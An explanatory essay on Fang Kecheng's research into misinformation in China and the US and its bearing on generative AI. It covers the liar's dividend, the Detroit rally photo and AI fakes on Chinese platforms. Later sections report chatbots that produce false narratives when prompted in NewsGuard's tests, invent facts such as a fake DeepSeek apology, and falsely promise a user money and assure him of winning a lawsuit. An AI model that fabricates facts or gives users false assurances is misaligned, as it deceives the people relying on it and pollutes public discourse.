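# Fang Kecheng on generative AI, misinformation and public discourse

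## Who Fang Kecheng is and what Fang's research says about falsehood

Fang Kecheng (方可成) is a journalism scholar at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) and a former political reporter. He studies Chinese media, propaganda and digital platforms, and comments on them in Chinese for a general audience. His commentary has also covered generative AI, software that produces new text, images, audio or video in response to instructions. CUHK's *Media Coverage* page lists his August 2024 essay on AI and the US election. His academic work on bad information mostly draws on older material. Three studies published between 2022 and 2024 explain how falsehoods gain an audience and how authorities suppress unwelcome claims, but contain little about AI.

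Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. Disinformation is false information that someone spreads to deceive. Both matter because they may affect public discourse, the open discussion through which people form views on shared affairs. Fang's work on China also covers rumors, which fit neither definition well because they lack official confirmation but may turn out to be true.

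### From the newsroom to CUHK

Fang earned bachelor's and master's degrees at Peking University. In *Being a Journalist in China*, a Made in China Journal podcast interview, he traced his choice of journalism to 2003, when newspaper reporting helped end a police detention system known as custody and repatriation, and journalists pressed the government for openness after it initially covered up the SARS outbreak. From 2010 to 2013 he worked at Southern Weekly, a state-owned Guangzhou newspaper that earned its own revenue. The central propaganda department sent orders daily through its Guangdong counterpart. It banned some subjects, required the paper to use the version from Xinhua, the state news agency, for others, and allowed the paper to cover some as long as it didn't play them up. After an accident, reporters raced to publish in the few hours before an order arrived.

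Fang completed a doctorate at the University of Pennsylvania in 2019 and joined CUHK that summer. According to CUHK, his dissertation mapped the ideological positions of 31 major Chinese outlets and traced how they shifted between 2010 and 2016. CUHK's staff page, *FANG, Kecheng*, lists his fields as journalism, political communication and digital media. The publications listed there include a paper on self-media (zimeiti, 自媒体), the Chinese accounts that individuals or small firms run on social platforms, often for profit. The staff page and most biographies list Fang as an assistant professor, but that looks out of date. In the episode notes on Rephonic's *实验室 Newslab Podcast* page, he is an assistant professor in a July episode and an associate professor (副教授) in a later one.

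Outside the university, Fang founded and edits Newslab (新闻实验室), a newsletter of media analysis. In 2024, Reletter's *新闻实验室Newsletter* page listed it as a twice-weekly publication by Fang and Ting Zhang. The Newslab podcast ran for 54 episodes before Fang closed it. One episode, recorded with another podcast in front of an audience in Hong Kong, was about the credibility of information amid a flood of AI-generated content, though the examples in its notes include the 1938 radio-drama panic and the fake-news trade in North Macedonia. Fang has also written in English, including a 2024 essay for the Made in China Journal on where reliable reporting survives in China.

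### Who gets to call a claim false

In a chapter for *Disinformation in the Global South* (2022), edited by Wasserman and Madrid-Morales, Fang examines how the Chinese party-state took over fact-checking and for what purpose. Fang opens with a case from Wuhan, where police announced on January 1, 2020, that they had summoned and punished eight people for spreading false information about a pneumonia. One of them, the ophthalmologist Li Wenliang, had warned former classmates two days earlier of seven SARS cases from a seafood market. The disease was COVID-19, not SARS, but the warning was right in substance, and Li himself died of COVID-19 on February 7.

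Fang draws on two older accounts of rumor. In 1966 the sociologist Shibutani called rumors "improvised news" because people who lack reliable information pool guesses and scraps of evidence to decide what to do. Kapferer added in 1990 that a source counts as official only because people agree on who has the authority to speak. If Kapferer is right, a campaign against rumors also defends somebody's authority.

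The main evidence comes from the COVID-19 sections of two websites. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, hosts the Joint Rumor-Debunking Platform, and Xinhua's website manages it. The technology company Tencent runs the other site, Jiao Zhen. Fang and a research assistant sampled every other day from January 18 to June 30, 2020, and collected 484 articles from the Joint Platform and 329 from Jiao Zhen. Because 62 appeared on both sites, they coded 751 articles by date, author, source, rating and topic. Fang also compared the design of the sites with that of three American fact-checkers, and read the regulator's articles on the pandemic and a human rights group's list of people the authorities had punished for online speech.

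The two Chinese sites looked like American fact-checking sites. Both used colored verdicts like PolitiFact's, green for true and red for false, and Jiao Zhen laid out its articles much as Snopes does. But neither site explained how it chose or rated claims. About nine articles in ten cited a single source (90.3% on the Joint Platform, 87.8% on Jiao Zhen), and articles that cited a government body never cited a second source. The sites rated every claim that questioned the government's response to the pandemic as false. In June, the Joint Platform labeled the claim that the pandemic had soured China's foreign relations a "false rumor", based on a government white paper and remarks by a vice-minister of foreign affairs.

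For a few weeks the commercial site, Jiao Zhen, did behave differently. In the first month, 74.3% of its articles concerned the virus and how to avoid it. From March on, 71.2% concerned the government's handling of the outbreak, all of it favorably. Over the whole period, experts made up 46.2% of Jiao Zhen's sources, against 11.2% on the Joint Platform, where government organizations made up 63.0%. Fang interprets the change in Jiao Zhen's coverage as the end of the interval between a crisis and the arrival of instructions, the same interval that Southern Weekly's reporters used to exploit. Readers may also have been asking more about policy than the virus by March, but that would hardly explain why all the coverage of the government's response was favorable.

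Alongside the verdicts, police across China had processed 5,511 cases of fabricating or deliberately spreading "fake and harmful information" by February 21. One article on a provincial regulator's work described the method as grabbing "with both hands," one to publish and the other to crack down. The platforms Weibo, WeChat and Douyin also promoted selected debunking articles through private messages and push notifications.

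The coding recorded sources and ratings but did not test whether each verdict was correct. Many of the medical articles may have been accurate. But Chen and Lu (2024), who later studied rumor-debunking on Chinese social media, point out that a claim the government debunks need not be false, only undesirable to the government. Fang leaves it to surveys and experiments to determine whether the sites persuaded anyone.

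### How an outlet builds its audience

*The dark side of entertainment* (Peng, Yang and Fang, 2023) examines where The Epoch Times finds readers for false stories. The New York outlet has roots in Falun Gong, the religious movement that China outlawed in the late 1990s. It began as a niche critic of the Chinese government and became influential in far-right US politics. Among the stories it promoted was the false claim that the Obama administration had planted a spy in Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. By November 2021 it had 9.1 million Facebook followers, more than Breitbart.

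Peng and colleagues distinguish a post's immediate effect (the likes, shares and comments it collects) from its ripple effect (growth in the outlet's followers and in engagement with its next posts). They analyzed 117,274 Facebook posts from 2013 to 2020. A topic model, which groups texts by the words that tend to occur together, gave each post a weight for US politics and another for China. They identified viral entertainment by its supplier. About 6.2% of posts credited one of ten companies, such as ViralHog, that invest in amateur clips with viral potential and license them to media outlets for $50 to $5,000 each.

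| Type of content | Engagement with the post itself | Engagement with later posts | Weekly follower growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viral entertaining video | About 25 times as high | About 8% higher for a rise of one standard deviation in its share | Up 0.13 points for each extra point of share |
| US politics | About 3.5 times as high | No significant effect | Down 0.02 points |
| China | More than 70% lower | No significant effect | Up 0.02 points |

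The engagement multiples come from a regression on the logarithm of engagement, so a coefficient of b means that engagement is multiplied by e^b. The coefficient for viral video was 3.20, which gives a multiple of about 24.5. For later posts, the model predicted each week's figures from those of the week before, over 418 weeks. The follower figures cover 179 weeks from August 2017. In December 2020, one extra percentage point of viral video corresponded to roughly 10,000 new followers.

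So partisan politics increased engagement with the post itself but didn't help growth, while the harmless clips did both. To check whether the clips were just raising engagement with more clips, Peng and colleagues excluded viral videos from the engagement count, and the result held.

The follower result is less certain. The Epoch Times invested heavily in Facebook advertising, and the paper's main follower model does not control for it, so advertising in the same weeks could explain some of the growth attributed to the videos. The data also cover only one outlet on one platform, and they measure attention but not belief. Someone who followed the page for its animal videos may have scrolled past every story about election fraud. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that gap, and they make no firm claim about whether the outlet used entertainment to spread its politics or just to make money.

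### Attacks on the speaker

Authorities and their supporters can also target the person who makes a claim. In *Wangbao (Cyberbullying) and Jubao (Reporting)*, Fang (2024) studied two methods used against critics of the Chinese party-state. Wangbao (网暴) is online bullying. Jubao (举报) means reporting someone to a platform or a regulator for allegedly harmful expression. The person reported can lose an account or a job, or be summoned by state security. Fang asked how targets tell state action from private action, and what part they think the state plays.

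The study drew on 25 campaigns between 2019 and 2022, interviews with 13 targets, and a survey of 52 journalists and content creators who had experienced politically motivated harassment. Most interviewees found it very hard to tell who was behind an attack. Chinese media range from People's Daily, the party's newspaper, through the nationalistic tabloid Global Times to self-media accounts that publish smears for traffic. The state is also divided. A reporter for a Western outlet believed that a city government had sponsored the abuse she received while covering a disaster there. The abuse stopped after her employer complained to the Foreign Ministry.

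Targets therefore suspect the state when an attack comes long after the offending work or lasts for weeks. Private mobs react to something recent, swear, get personal, and lose interest within days. The policy analyst Vicky Xiuzhong Xu co-wrote a report on Uyghur forced labor that appeared in March 2020, but the main wave of abuse against her came in April 2021, just after a state campaign over Xinjiang cotton.

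Fang uses such accounts to build a scale of perceived state involvement. At the highest level, the state initiates the campaign. In July 2021 a Foreign Ministry spokesperson ridiculed a Bloomberg ranking of countries' COVID-19 resilience, and state media and private users then attacked its authors. At the middle level, private users start the campaign and the state endorses it. State media praised the film director Chloé Zhao until nationalistic users dug up her mild criticism of China. State outlets then joined the attack, and censors banned discussion of her film. At the lowest level, the state merely tolerates the abuse, which usually targets private citizens. One interviewee reported her attackers to Weibo, which did nothing, although mass reporting of critics often gets their accounts suspended.

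Fang calls this arrangement strategic ambiguity because it leaves the state room to deny involvement. In *Online Harassment in Authoritarian and Semi-democratic States*, the introduction to the journal issue that carried the paper, Zhang (2024) adds that using private proxies is cheap. Targets who perceived state involvement often censored themselves or withdrew from public debate. In the survey, 80.8% reported significant emotional distress, and 53.8% feared that their parents might lose their pensions. Fang also found that the smears seldom dealt with what the targets had published, because addressing it would have opened the subject to discussion.

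The word "strategic" implies a purpose that the interviews cannot establish. Fang says plainly that the paper does not try to determine how much the state was actually involved in any case. The percentages also don't measure how common harassment is, because Fang used chains of acquaintances to recruit only people who had already been harassed.

### From these studies to AI

Little in the three studies depends on how convincing a fake is. The Joint Platform relied on a red label and an official statement, The Epoch Times built its following on real clips, and the people attacking Xu and Zhao mostly repeated the word "traitor." The state dominates the two Chinese studies, but The Epoch Times developed in opposition to Beijing and found its American audience without Beijing's help. Platforms matter in all three studies because they choose what to promote and whose complaints to act on. Ordinary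 users matter too, because they pass on rumors, follow a page for its videos, or report a stranger to the authorities.

AI comes up only briefly in this research. One interviewee in the harassment study thought the malicious messages she received might be coming from government-run AI, paid commentators or annoyed readers. Fang's *Appendices* to that paper show that the survey asked about manipulated images but not how they were made.

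Fang does not draw conclusions about generative AI in these works, so what follows is an inference. If the falsehoods in these cases worked mainly through distribution and authority, cheaper fabrication should matter most where it strengthens either one. An outlet that paid $50 or more for a clip could generate one for less, and a target of harassment who already could not tell officials from volunteers would have to rule out machines as well. A state debunking site would gain little, because it already managed without fabricated evidence. However, the debunking articles and Facebook posts end in 2020 and the harassment cases in 2022, so the studies offer almost no evidence about a period in which anyone can produce convincing text and video at will.

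## The 2024 election essay: when real evidence can be dismissed as AI

Fang's August 2024 essay is titled, in translation, "The first-ever 'AI election': has media technology changed politics?" Only a short extract is available, in a CUHK listing dated August 29 that does not name the outlet. Fang writes that because AI-generated images can pass for genuine ones, Trump's followers could fall into a closed loop of logic, dismissing any information that conflicts with their beliefs as AI forgery. The extract breaks off as he is ranking this effect among those AI might have on politics, so his ranking and his answer to the title's question are unknown.

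How convincing a fake was hardly mattered in Fang's earlier studies. It matters in this essay because true photographs become easier to deny as forgeries improve, even if nobody has made a fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the usual term for this problem, the liar's dividend, which is the advantage a person gains by dismissing true evidence as fake once convincing fakes are known to exist. Fang does not use the term in the extract, and his emphasis is slightly different. The liar's dividend benefits whoever makes the denial, usually a politician, while Fang describes an audience that can deny the evidence on its own.

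### The Detroit photograph

The obvious case from that month is Trump's false claim that AI had generated a photograph of the large crowd at Kamala Harris and Tim Walz's rally in Detroit on August 7, which Michigan Public's *Why false claims that a picture of a Kamala Harris rally was ...* (2024) recounts. GZERO Media's *Trump's crowd-size lies get an AI upgrade* reproduces his Truth Social post, in which he wrote that there was nobody at the plane and that Harris had "A.I.'d" the picture. The Benton Institute's *Trump speeds AI-driven truth decay* reports that many people confirmed they had seen the crowd there, and that many had taken their own photographs.

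Fang does not mention the photograph in the extract, so the case cannot be credited to him. The general argument was also not new when CUHK listed the essay. Griffin (2024) had suggested on August 12, in *Donald Trump is invoking AI in the most dangerous possible way*, that the real danger of AI might be that people disbelieve real things. The Benton Institute attributed much the same view to many experts.

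The accusation soon reached Chinese-speaking users. The Taiwan FactCheck Center's *【錯誤】網傳「賀錦麗團隊使用AI造假集會人潮」?* (2024) examined two images shared as evidence that Harris's team had faked its crowds. One was a European Pressphoto Agency photograph, taken in Detroit on August 7, of Harris leaving her plane and waving to supporters. Skeptics concluded that AI had made it because the fuselage did not reflect the crowd, but other agencies' photographs and live broadcasts showed similar scenes. A science teacher told the checkers that the photographer had probably used a long lens from far away, and that the crowd stood in a dim hangar, so too little reflected light may have reached the camera. The angle could also have kept the crowd out of the reflection.

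The other image showed a Harris supporter with four arms. AI had generated this one, but it came from a satirical account on X, and the Harris campaign had never posted or shared it.

The image of the four-armed supporter could not mislead people about the crowd's size, since anyone could see that it was fake. But it worked rather well as evidence that the campaign was faking its crowds, provided the viewer did not ask who had made it. An obvious fake can therefore help to discredit a real photograph. The missing reflection also helped, because people could spot it for themselves, while explaining it correctly took some knowledge of optics.

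### What a photograph is worth

A small calculation shows how doubt about fakes weakens real evidence. The numbers are invented for illustration and are not Fang's. Suppose a viewer gives an event a 20% chance of having happened. If it did happen, a photograph of it would appear 90% of the time. If it did not, a fake photograph would appear with some probability f. By Bayes' rule, the viewer who sees a photograph should now believe in the event with probability

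(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × f).

The table gives the result for three values of f, and adds a more hostile viewer who starts at 2%.

| Chance of a fake if the event did not happen (f) | Belief after the photo, starting from 20% | Belief after the photo, starting from 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 65% |
| 30% | 43% | 6% |
| 90% | 20% | 2% |

When fakes are rare, one photograph can persuade even a hostile viewer that the event probably happened. When the rate of fakes is 30%, it barely changes that viewer's opinion. At 90%, a photograph is as likely to appear without the event as with it, so it is no evidence that the event happened.

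The calculation depends on the viewer's own estimate of f, which may be far from the true rate. Alarm about fakes could raise that estimate by itself. In a Pew survey from September 2024, 57% of US adults were highly concerned that people would use AI to fake material about the candidates or the election, and another 25% were somewhat concerned, according to 邱, in *總統選舉AI造假大爆發 美國民眾認科技平台未善盡社會責任*. Some 39% thought that people were mostly using AI badly in the campaign, while 5% thought the use was mostly good. The survey figures do not show how many of the people who were worried went on to doubt a particular picture.

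A viewer with this ordinary level of caution can still learn from evidence. Suppose five strangers each post a photograph of the crowd, and the 30% applies to each photograph separately. The viewer who began at 20% should end up at about 98%. But if the same viewer assumes that one campaign would have forged the whole set, five photographs are no stronger evidence than one, and belief stays at about 43%.

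Fang's closed loop goes further than either. The follower he describes applies a low value of f to welcome images and a high one to unwelcome images, and suspects each new witness of forgery too. Better photographs can't break this loop; something has to persuade the follower that at least one witness is independent.

GZERO Media notes that Trump had lied about crowd sizes for years, and people can assume a conspiracy without image generators. But AI makes the accusation that a crowd was faked sound more plausible, even when it is false. Forging a large crowd from several angles used to take skilled people and time, but now one person might do it in an afternoon.

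### Whether warnings and denials work

Experiments support parts of this argument. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) reports two online survey experiments in which some participants were told about deepfakes, realistic synthetic videos of real people, before watching political videos. The warning did not make participants better at spotting manipulated videos, but it made them more likely to call videos fake, including real ones. In the calculation, the warning raised f generally, whereas Fang describes selective suspicion.

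In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested whether politicians benefit from falsely dismissing real scandals as misinformation. In five survey experiments, they presented more than 15,000 American adults with real political scandals and invented responses from the politicians involved. False claims of misinformation won politicians more support than silence or an apology. These claims worked across partisan groups, which suggests that they sway people beyond a politician's loyal followers.

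But while the denials worked against written reports, they largely failed against video. They also did not lower general trust in the media. Both results count against the strongest reading of Fang's argument, in which any unwelcome information can be dismissed as AI. The video result may not last, because the experiments predate the public release of realistic video generators. If people trusted the videos because video was hard to fake, denials should work better as faking it gets easier. The experiments did not test a photograph of a rally, which probably falls somewhere between text and video.

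Observing a closed loop would require following people over months, and neither experiment did. A participant who doubts one video after a warning might still accept later ones. There is also no good measure of how many people believed Trump's claim about Detroit, or how many believed it only because of AI.

### The alarmed view and the skeptical one

Much of the alarm about generative AI is instead about how easily it produces falsehoods. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, ran an early and much-quoted test in January 2023. Its analysts prompted ChatGPT with 100 false narratives from their database, and the chatbot wrote false and misleading text for 80 of them. The problem persisted as models improved. In NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, ten leading chatbots repeated false claims on news topics 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same year, the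 share of prompts the chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, so part of the rise came from chatbots answering questions they would once have refused.

These tests measure what a chatbot will produce when somebody pushes it. Some of the prompts imitate someone trying to spread a falsehood, so the percentages don't describe ordinary conversations. They also don't measure whether anyone reads or believes the output.

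In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), Simon and Altay argue that predictions that AI would seriously damage the 2024 elections were overblown. They reason that people's attention is limited, so more false content does not necessarily reach more people, and that most voters are hard to persuade, whether a person or a machine wrote the message. Kapoor and Narayanan reached a similar conclusion in December 2024 after reviewing 78 election deepfakes. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them, and judged that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

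Reporting on the US campaign mostly fits this picture. The campaign began with a robocall to New Hampshire voters that used AI to imitate Joe Biden's voice. Within days the Federal Communications Commission banned AI-generated voices in robocalls, and sixteen states passed laws on AI. By December, Tuquero (2024) had concluded in *'Not the AI election'* that AI did not define the campaign. The quick response may be part of the reason, so the outcome is weaker evidence that there was never a danger.

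Many of the fakes that did spread were jokes. An 18-second video showed Trump and Harris holding hands on a beach and kissing, followed by a pregnancy and a baby. 邱 (2024), in *【謠言風向球】從迷因到助選 AI生成影像攪動2024美國大選*, points out the twisted fingers and a middle finger that vanishes during a hug. Merica and Swenson (2024), in *Many political AI deepfakes are totally cartoonish*, found much the same but held that the technology was still shaping the election. An image can help a campaign without fooling anyone. Trump posted an AI-generated image of Taylor Swift dressed as Uncle Sam, with a false claim that she had endorsed him. Days later he conceded that the images were not real and told Fox Business that other people had made them up, as WBHM's *How AI-generated memes are changing the 2024 election* (2024) reports. The same month, he also dismissed a real photograph as AI. In July 2025, as president,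 he posted a plainly fake video of Barack Obama's arrest, which DW's *Fact check* (2025) describes as one of a series.

A few fakes were meant to be believed. After the attempt on Trump's life on July 13, 2024, a video circulated that appeared to show him praising Huawei in an interview three days before the shooting. Somebody had altered footage from a 2023 interview, and the mouths did not move naturally. The skeptics can fairly reply that this was a familiar kind of deception made with a new tool, and that fact-checkers caught it.

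Their evidence is weaker against Fang's argument than against NewsGuard's, because a count of deepfakes leaves out the Detroit photograph, a real picture that people refused to accept as real. 邱 does include such cases, listing "real images taken for AI" as one of four types of AI rumor in the race, along with memes, smears and synthetic campaigners. Nobody seems to have a good figure for how common that type was.

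Skeptics have a better argument than the count, which is that someone determined to disbelieve in Harris's crowd was probably not going to vote for her, and without AI would have blamed camera angles or paid extras. If so, the disbelief came from partisanship, and AI only supplied the excuse. That seems right for the most committed followers, who are the people Fang names, but less so for viewers with no strong view, who start nearer 20% than 2% and for whom a photograph used to settle the matter. These viewers have the most to lose from a higher f, and the wide appeal of the denials that Schiff and colleagues tested suggests that such denials can persuade them.

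Fang shares one premise with the alarmed side, that AI images are now good enough to pass for real. But the harm he describes is that followers end up rejecting true information, while NewsGuard is concerned with the spread of false claims. The extract does not address whether fakes changed votes in 2024, which is the skeptics' main subject. His Epoch Times study, in which real clips built the audience, is consistent with the skeptics' view that misinformation is not limited by supply, although he does not make that connection himself. He says followers *could* fall into the loop, but the surviving lines give no estimate of how many had.

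## AI-generated content and invented facts on Chinese platforms

The follower in Fang's 2024 essay rejects true information as forged. On Chinese platforms, the more familiar complaint is that people believe false information made with AI. Some account holders use AI to produce more of it because they earn money from views. In other cases, a chatbot produces a made-up fact and people share it, believing it is true.

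No column, interview or talk has turned up in which Fang explains his view of the flood of AI content or of chatbots' errors, though Newslab's back issues may well contain one. The closest he is known to have come is a live podcast episode about credibility amid that flood. His published work does cover the self-media business, the supply of reliable reporting and the duties of platforms, all relevant here.

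### Invented news for traffic

In April 2023, police in Gansu province investigated a fabricated report that a train had hit road workers and killed nine. According to 林 (2023) in *chatgpt不是萬能，AI對話式機器人正確性存疑*, 21 accounts, all belonging to one self-media company in Shenzhen, had posted the story, and it had drawn more than 15,000 views. The company's legal representative admitted that he had used ChatGPT to rework trending news into different versions to gain traffic. Posting many versions at once got the story past Baidu's content review.

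The company could have copied one text 21 times for free without AI, but it apparently needed 21 versions that did not look like copies, and rewriting by hand takes time. A version is worth posting if its views multiplied by the payment per view exceed the cost of making it. The Gansu story averaged about 714 views per account. If a platform paid 10 yuan per thousand views, which is a guess, each version would earn about 7 yuan. That would be a loss if a writer charged 50 yuan per version, but a profit if software produced it for half a yuan. Software would lower the break-even point from 5,000 views to 50.

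So output can grow much faster than the audience does. Simon and Altay's point about limited attention still holds, because rival companies doing the same thing would split the same readers among more posts. But at 50 views per post, companies can publish many posts before any of them loses money. Whether that harms readers depends on what the posts displace, which view counts don't measure.

Fang's research is more relevant to the motive for publishing invented facts than to the use of AI to produce them. CUHK lists his 2021 paper *What is Zimeiti?*, whose subtitle refers to "the commercial logic of content provision" on Chinese social media. The Shenzhen company followed a commercial logic too, but the paper came out the year before ChatGPT, so it cannot show what AI changed. His later harassment study mentions self-media accounts that published smears for traffic, with no known use of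 AI.

A company in Changsha used AI to invent a more political story, in which a fruit vendor in Jinan, the capital of Shandong province, was fined 1.4 million yuan ($195,000) for lacking a business license. Sixth Tone's *Death, Bans, and Fines* includes it in a report on a list of viral AI-generated fakes highlighted by China's top internet authority. The list also included stories that Guangzhou had banned food delivery and that the mortality rate of the generation born after 1980 was 5.2% in 2024. A story about officials punishing a small trader hardly needs a convincing picture to spread, because many readers will already find it believable and share it in anger.

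The list should be read with caution, though, because it comes from the regulator that hosts the Joint Rumor-Debunking Platform. Two of these three stories are accusations that local authorities were heavy-handed. This may reflect what AI users invent, or only what the regulator most wants to discourage.

### How much of it there is, and who falls for it

Firm numbers are scarce. TechNode's *DeepSeek's popularity fuels concerns over misinformation* (2025) described AI-generated misinformation as flooding public networks after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Viral cases support the claim that such material exists and spreads, but they don't measure its share of what people read.

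A small classroom exercise gives some idea of how well people recognize fakes. 王 and 封 (2025) report that in early 2025, eight groups of first-year students at Nanjing University had to pick the one true image out of five. The images showed the Hollywood sign burning in the California fires, the physician Zhang Wenhong selling goods on a livestream, DeepSeek's founder replying to praise of the company, a small boy under the rubble of the Shigatse earthquake, and the actor Daniel Wu announcing that he would sell an online English course. Only two groups correctly chose Wu. The other six chose fakes that had already been widely debunked.

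Groups guessing at random would get 1.6 right on average, and would get two or more right about half the time. The students did no better than chance, but eight groups are far too few to say much about students in general. Wu's English course was true but sounded unlikely, so the groups may have been judging by plausibility, which is usually sensible. Because each group could pick only one image, every wrong answer both accepted a fake and rejected a true item, so the exercise cannot separate gullibility from the excessive suspicion in Fang's election essay.

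Platforms catch some of the cruder operators. 贵阳晚报 (2026), a Guiyang newspaper, reports on a worker who asked the chatbot Doubao about AI businesses for young people and, on its advice, spent 50,000 yuan on servers and nearly 500 accounts. The short-video platform where he promoted the business banned his accounts for bulk registration and near-identical content. He had made the mistake that the Shenzhen company avoided. The case shows that platforms can enforce their rules, but not how many operators with better rewriting go unnoticed.

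### When a chatbot invents the story

A hallucination is a false statement that an AI model presents as fact. In *DeepSeek与AI幻觉*, a report from Tsinghua University, 张 (2025) describes it as a plausible guess driven by statistical probability. A language model generates text that is likely to follow the text before it, and a false detail can be as likely as a true one. 张 distinguishes factual hallucinations, which contradict verifiable facts, from faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from what the user asked for or supplied.

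One of 张's examples began with a request for cases of DeepSeek's use in finance. According to the answer, the securities firm Guosen had put a DeepSeek model into its app and cut the risk of data leaks by 90%. The named firm, named product and round percentage make the answer read like a press release, and a user who pasted it into a post would have no obvious reason to doubt it.

*New sources of inaccuracy?*, a commentary in a Harvard journal on misinformation, argues that researchers should ask whether generative AI systems are a new source of inaccuracy, because they neither understand accuracy nor intend to deceive. It treats hallucination as a distinct form of misinformation. Its opening example is Google's AI Overview, which in February 2025 cited an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. The example is slightly awkward, since a person wrote the joke and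 Google's system only failed to recognize it, whereas the Guosen answer is closer to pure invention.

In July 2025 a false story spread that the company DeepSeek had apologized to the actor Wang Yibo. Its chatbot had generated an apology, users posted the text, and other accounts repeated it as news. The story spread partly because "DeepSeek" means both the company and the chatbot, so a headline about an apology from DeepSeek could describe the generated text even though the firm had not decided to apologize. By then, readers were also used to seeing chatbot output as news. TechNode reports that topics trending that spring included DeepSeek's comments on jobs that AI cannot replace and its picks for China's most livable cities.

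The problem depends not only on how often models hallucinate but also on which answers people post, and invented answers tend to be more striking. If 50 of 1,000 answers are false, and users post one in ten of the false answers but one in a hundred of the true ones, the public sees about 5 false answers and 9 or 10 true ones. Roughly a third of the posted answers are then false, compared with 5% of the answers the models gave. These figures are made up, but the effect should run in the same direction wherever surprise drives sharing.

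Measured error rates can be much higher than 5%. A Tsinghua report found that DeepSeek-V3, now an old model, had a hallucination rate of 29.67% on a test of factual questions. That figure can't be applied to newer models or everyday requests, but users still complain about errors. 贵阳晚报 found more than 6,000 comments under a Xiaohongshu post that invited people to share their strangest chatbot exchanges. One user had photographed an old potato with brown streaks to ask if it was safe, and the chatbot identified it as an edible yacon. In another case, Doubao promised money to a Mr. Li, then withdrew the promise, saying that it was only an AI and could not make transfers. He asked Doubao for legal advice, and it drafted a complaint and assured him that he would win. He sued its operator in May 2026.

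The 6,000 comments don't show how often chatbots make these errors, because a thread of complaints attracts people with complaints. Most of the errors also affected only the users, who lost money or risked a bad dinner, and did not enter public discourse. The newspaper itself came closer to bringing chatbot errors into public discourse. Its reporter asked DeepSeek when chatbots make things up and printed the answer, a list of seven weak areas that includes recent events, obscure subjects and going along with the user's assumptions. The list is reasonable, but the apology reached the public in the same way, as a chatbot's answer that appeared in the news on the chatbot's own authority.

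Invented facts may also end up in the models' training data. Chow's *DeepSeek sheds light on data collection for AI training* describes a disclosure in which DeepSeek warned of hallucination and abuse, and explained that its early training data comes mainly from public online information and authorized third parties. A false story that enough sites repeat becomes part of that public information. DeepSeek filters its data, but a filter would have to detect a falsehood that the people repeating the story had missed.

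Fang's work connects to hallucination most closely through Kapferer's point that official authority rests on agreement. People could come to grant a chatbot that authority simply by quoting it. Shibutani's "improvised news" fits hallucination less well, because the apology to Wang had no event behind it for people to make sense of.

### Where readers could check

The damage an invented story does depends partly on whether readers can find a reliable report to compare it with. Fang's 2024 essay for the Made in China Journal, *Quality Journalism in China Is Not Dead; It's Just More Dispersed Than Ever*, is unexpectedly hopeful about this and maps where reliable information thrives under tightening restrictions. Two of his other papers from that year also cover journalism outside the mainland's big newsrooms. One, with Luo, is about citizen journalism by a Chinese-speaking community on Instagram,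 and the other, with Feng and Tse, is about community newspapers in Hong Kong.

AI could worsen one drawback of dispersed reporting, although this is an inference and not Fang's argument. Readers who depend on scattered small accounts, rather than one trusted newspaper, have to judge whether to trust each account, often in the same feed where self-media companies post. If those companies can cheaply imitate the look of careful reporting, good small accounts will find it harder to stand out. 王 and 封 want journalism to repair the information ecosystem, but it is unclear who would do this where reporting is so dispersed.

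Paying for reporting is a further difficulty. In September 2023, according to the Chinese University of Hong Kong's *傳媒報導*, Fang told an interviewer that news was no longer a "good business". He noted that some countries had tried to make social platforms pay for the news they use, and the report's headline also includes a suggestion that outlets hold events to earn money from their brands. He was not talking about AI, but inventing a story has since become much cheaper, while sending a reporter to Jinan to ask about a fruit vendor costs about the same as before.

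His clearest remarks on remedies come from a 2022 press report that the Chinese University of Hong Kong lists as *The Chinese fact checkers taking on the Covid infodemic*. He argued that independent fact-checkers would take a long time to get results on their own, and that big technology companies should support them and promote their work. He was disappointed that Chinese platforms had done so little. They clearly had the means, since they already promoted official debunking articles. He also warned that survival strategies that help fact-checkers elsewhere were hard to adopt on the mainland.

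The Nanjing exercise partly supports him. Fact-checkers had widely debunked the fakes, but six groups still chose them, so publishing a correction is not enough. However, the students may have seen the corrections and forgotten them, in which case promoting corrections more would help less than he hoped. China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. Fang does not appear to have commented publicly on those rules.

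### Whether Fang's position has changed

Fang's call for platforms to support fact-checkers dates from June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release. Two columns followed in July 2023. The first began with a celebrity tutor's attack on journalism degrees and asked what media literacy can do for people surrounded by information. The second, a week later, was about Threads, Meta's new text-based network. In the Chinese University of Hong Kong's extract, he takes the network's early success as a sign that people still wanted public conversation in writing, but worries about Meta, which already owned Facebook and Instagram. Neither extract mentions AI, though ChatGPT was already famous. In September he gave the interview about the news business.

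AI first becomes a main subject in the election essay of August 2024. A few weeks later, Newslab published an issue on sexual deepfakes in South Korea, where a user on X had exposed many cases, according to the Reletter listing. It is unclear from the listing whether Fang or Ting Zhang wrote the issue, which dealt with sexual abuse rather than political falsehood. The essay on quality journalism also appeared in 2024.

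That leaves one dated text on AI and misinformation that is certainly Fang's, and nothing from 2025 or 2026 to compare it with. His interest moved from platforms and fact-checkers in 2022 to AI images in 2024, but there is too little evidence to tell whether his views changed.
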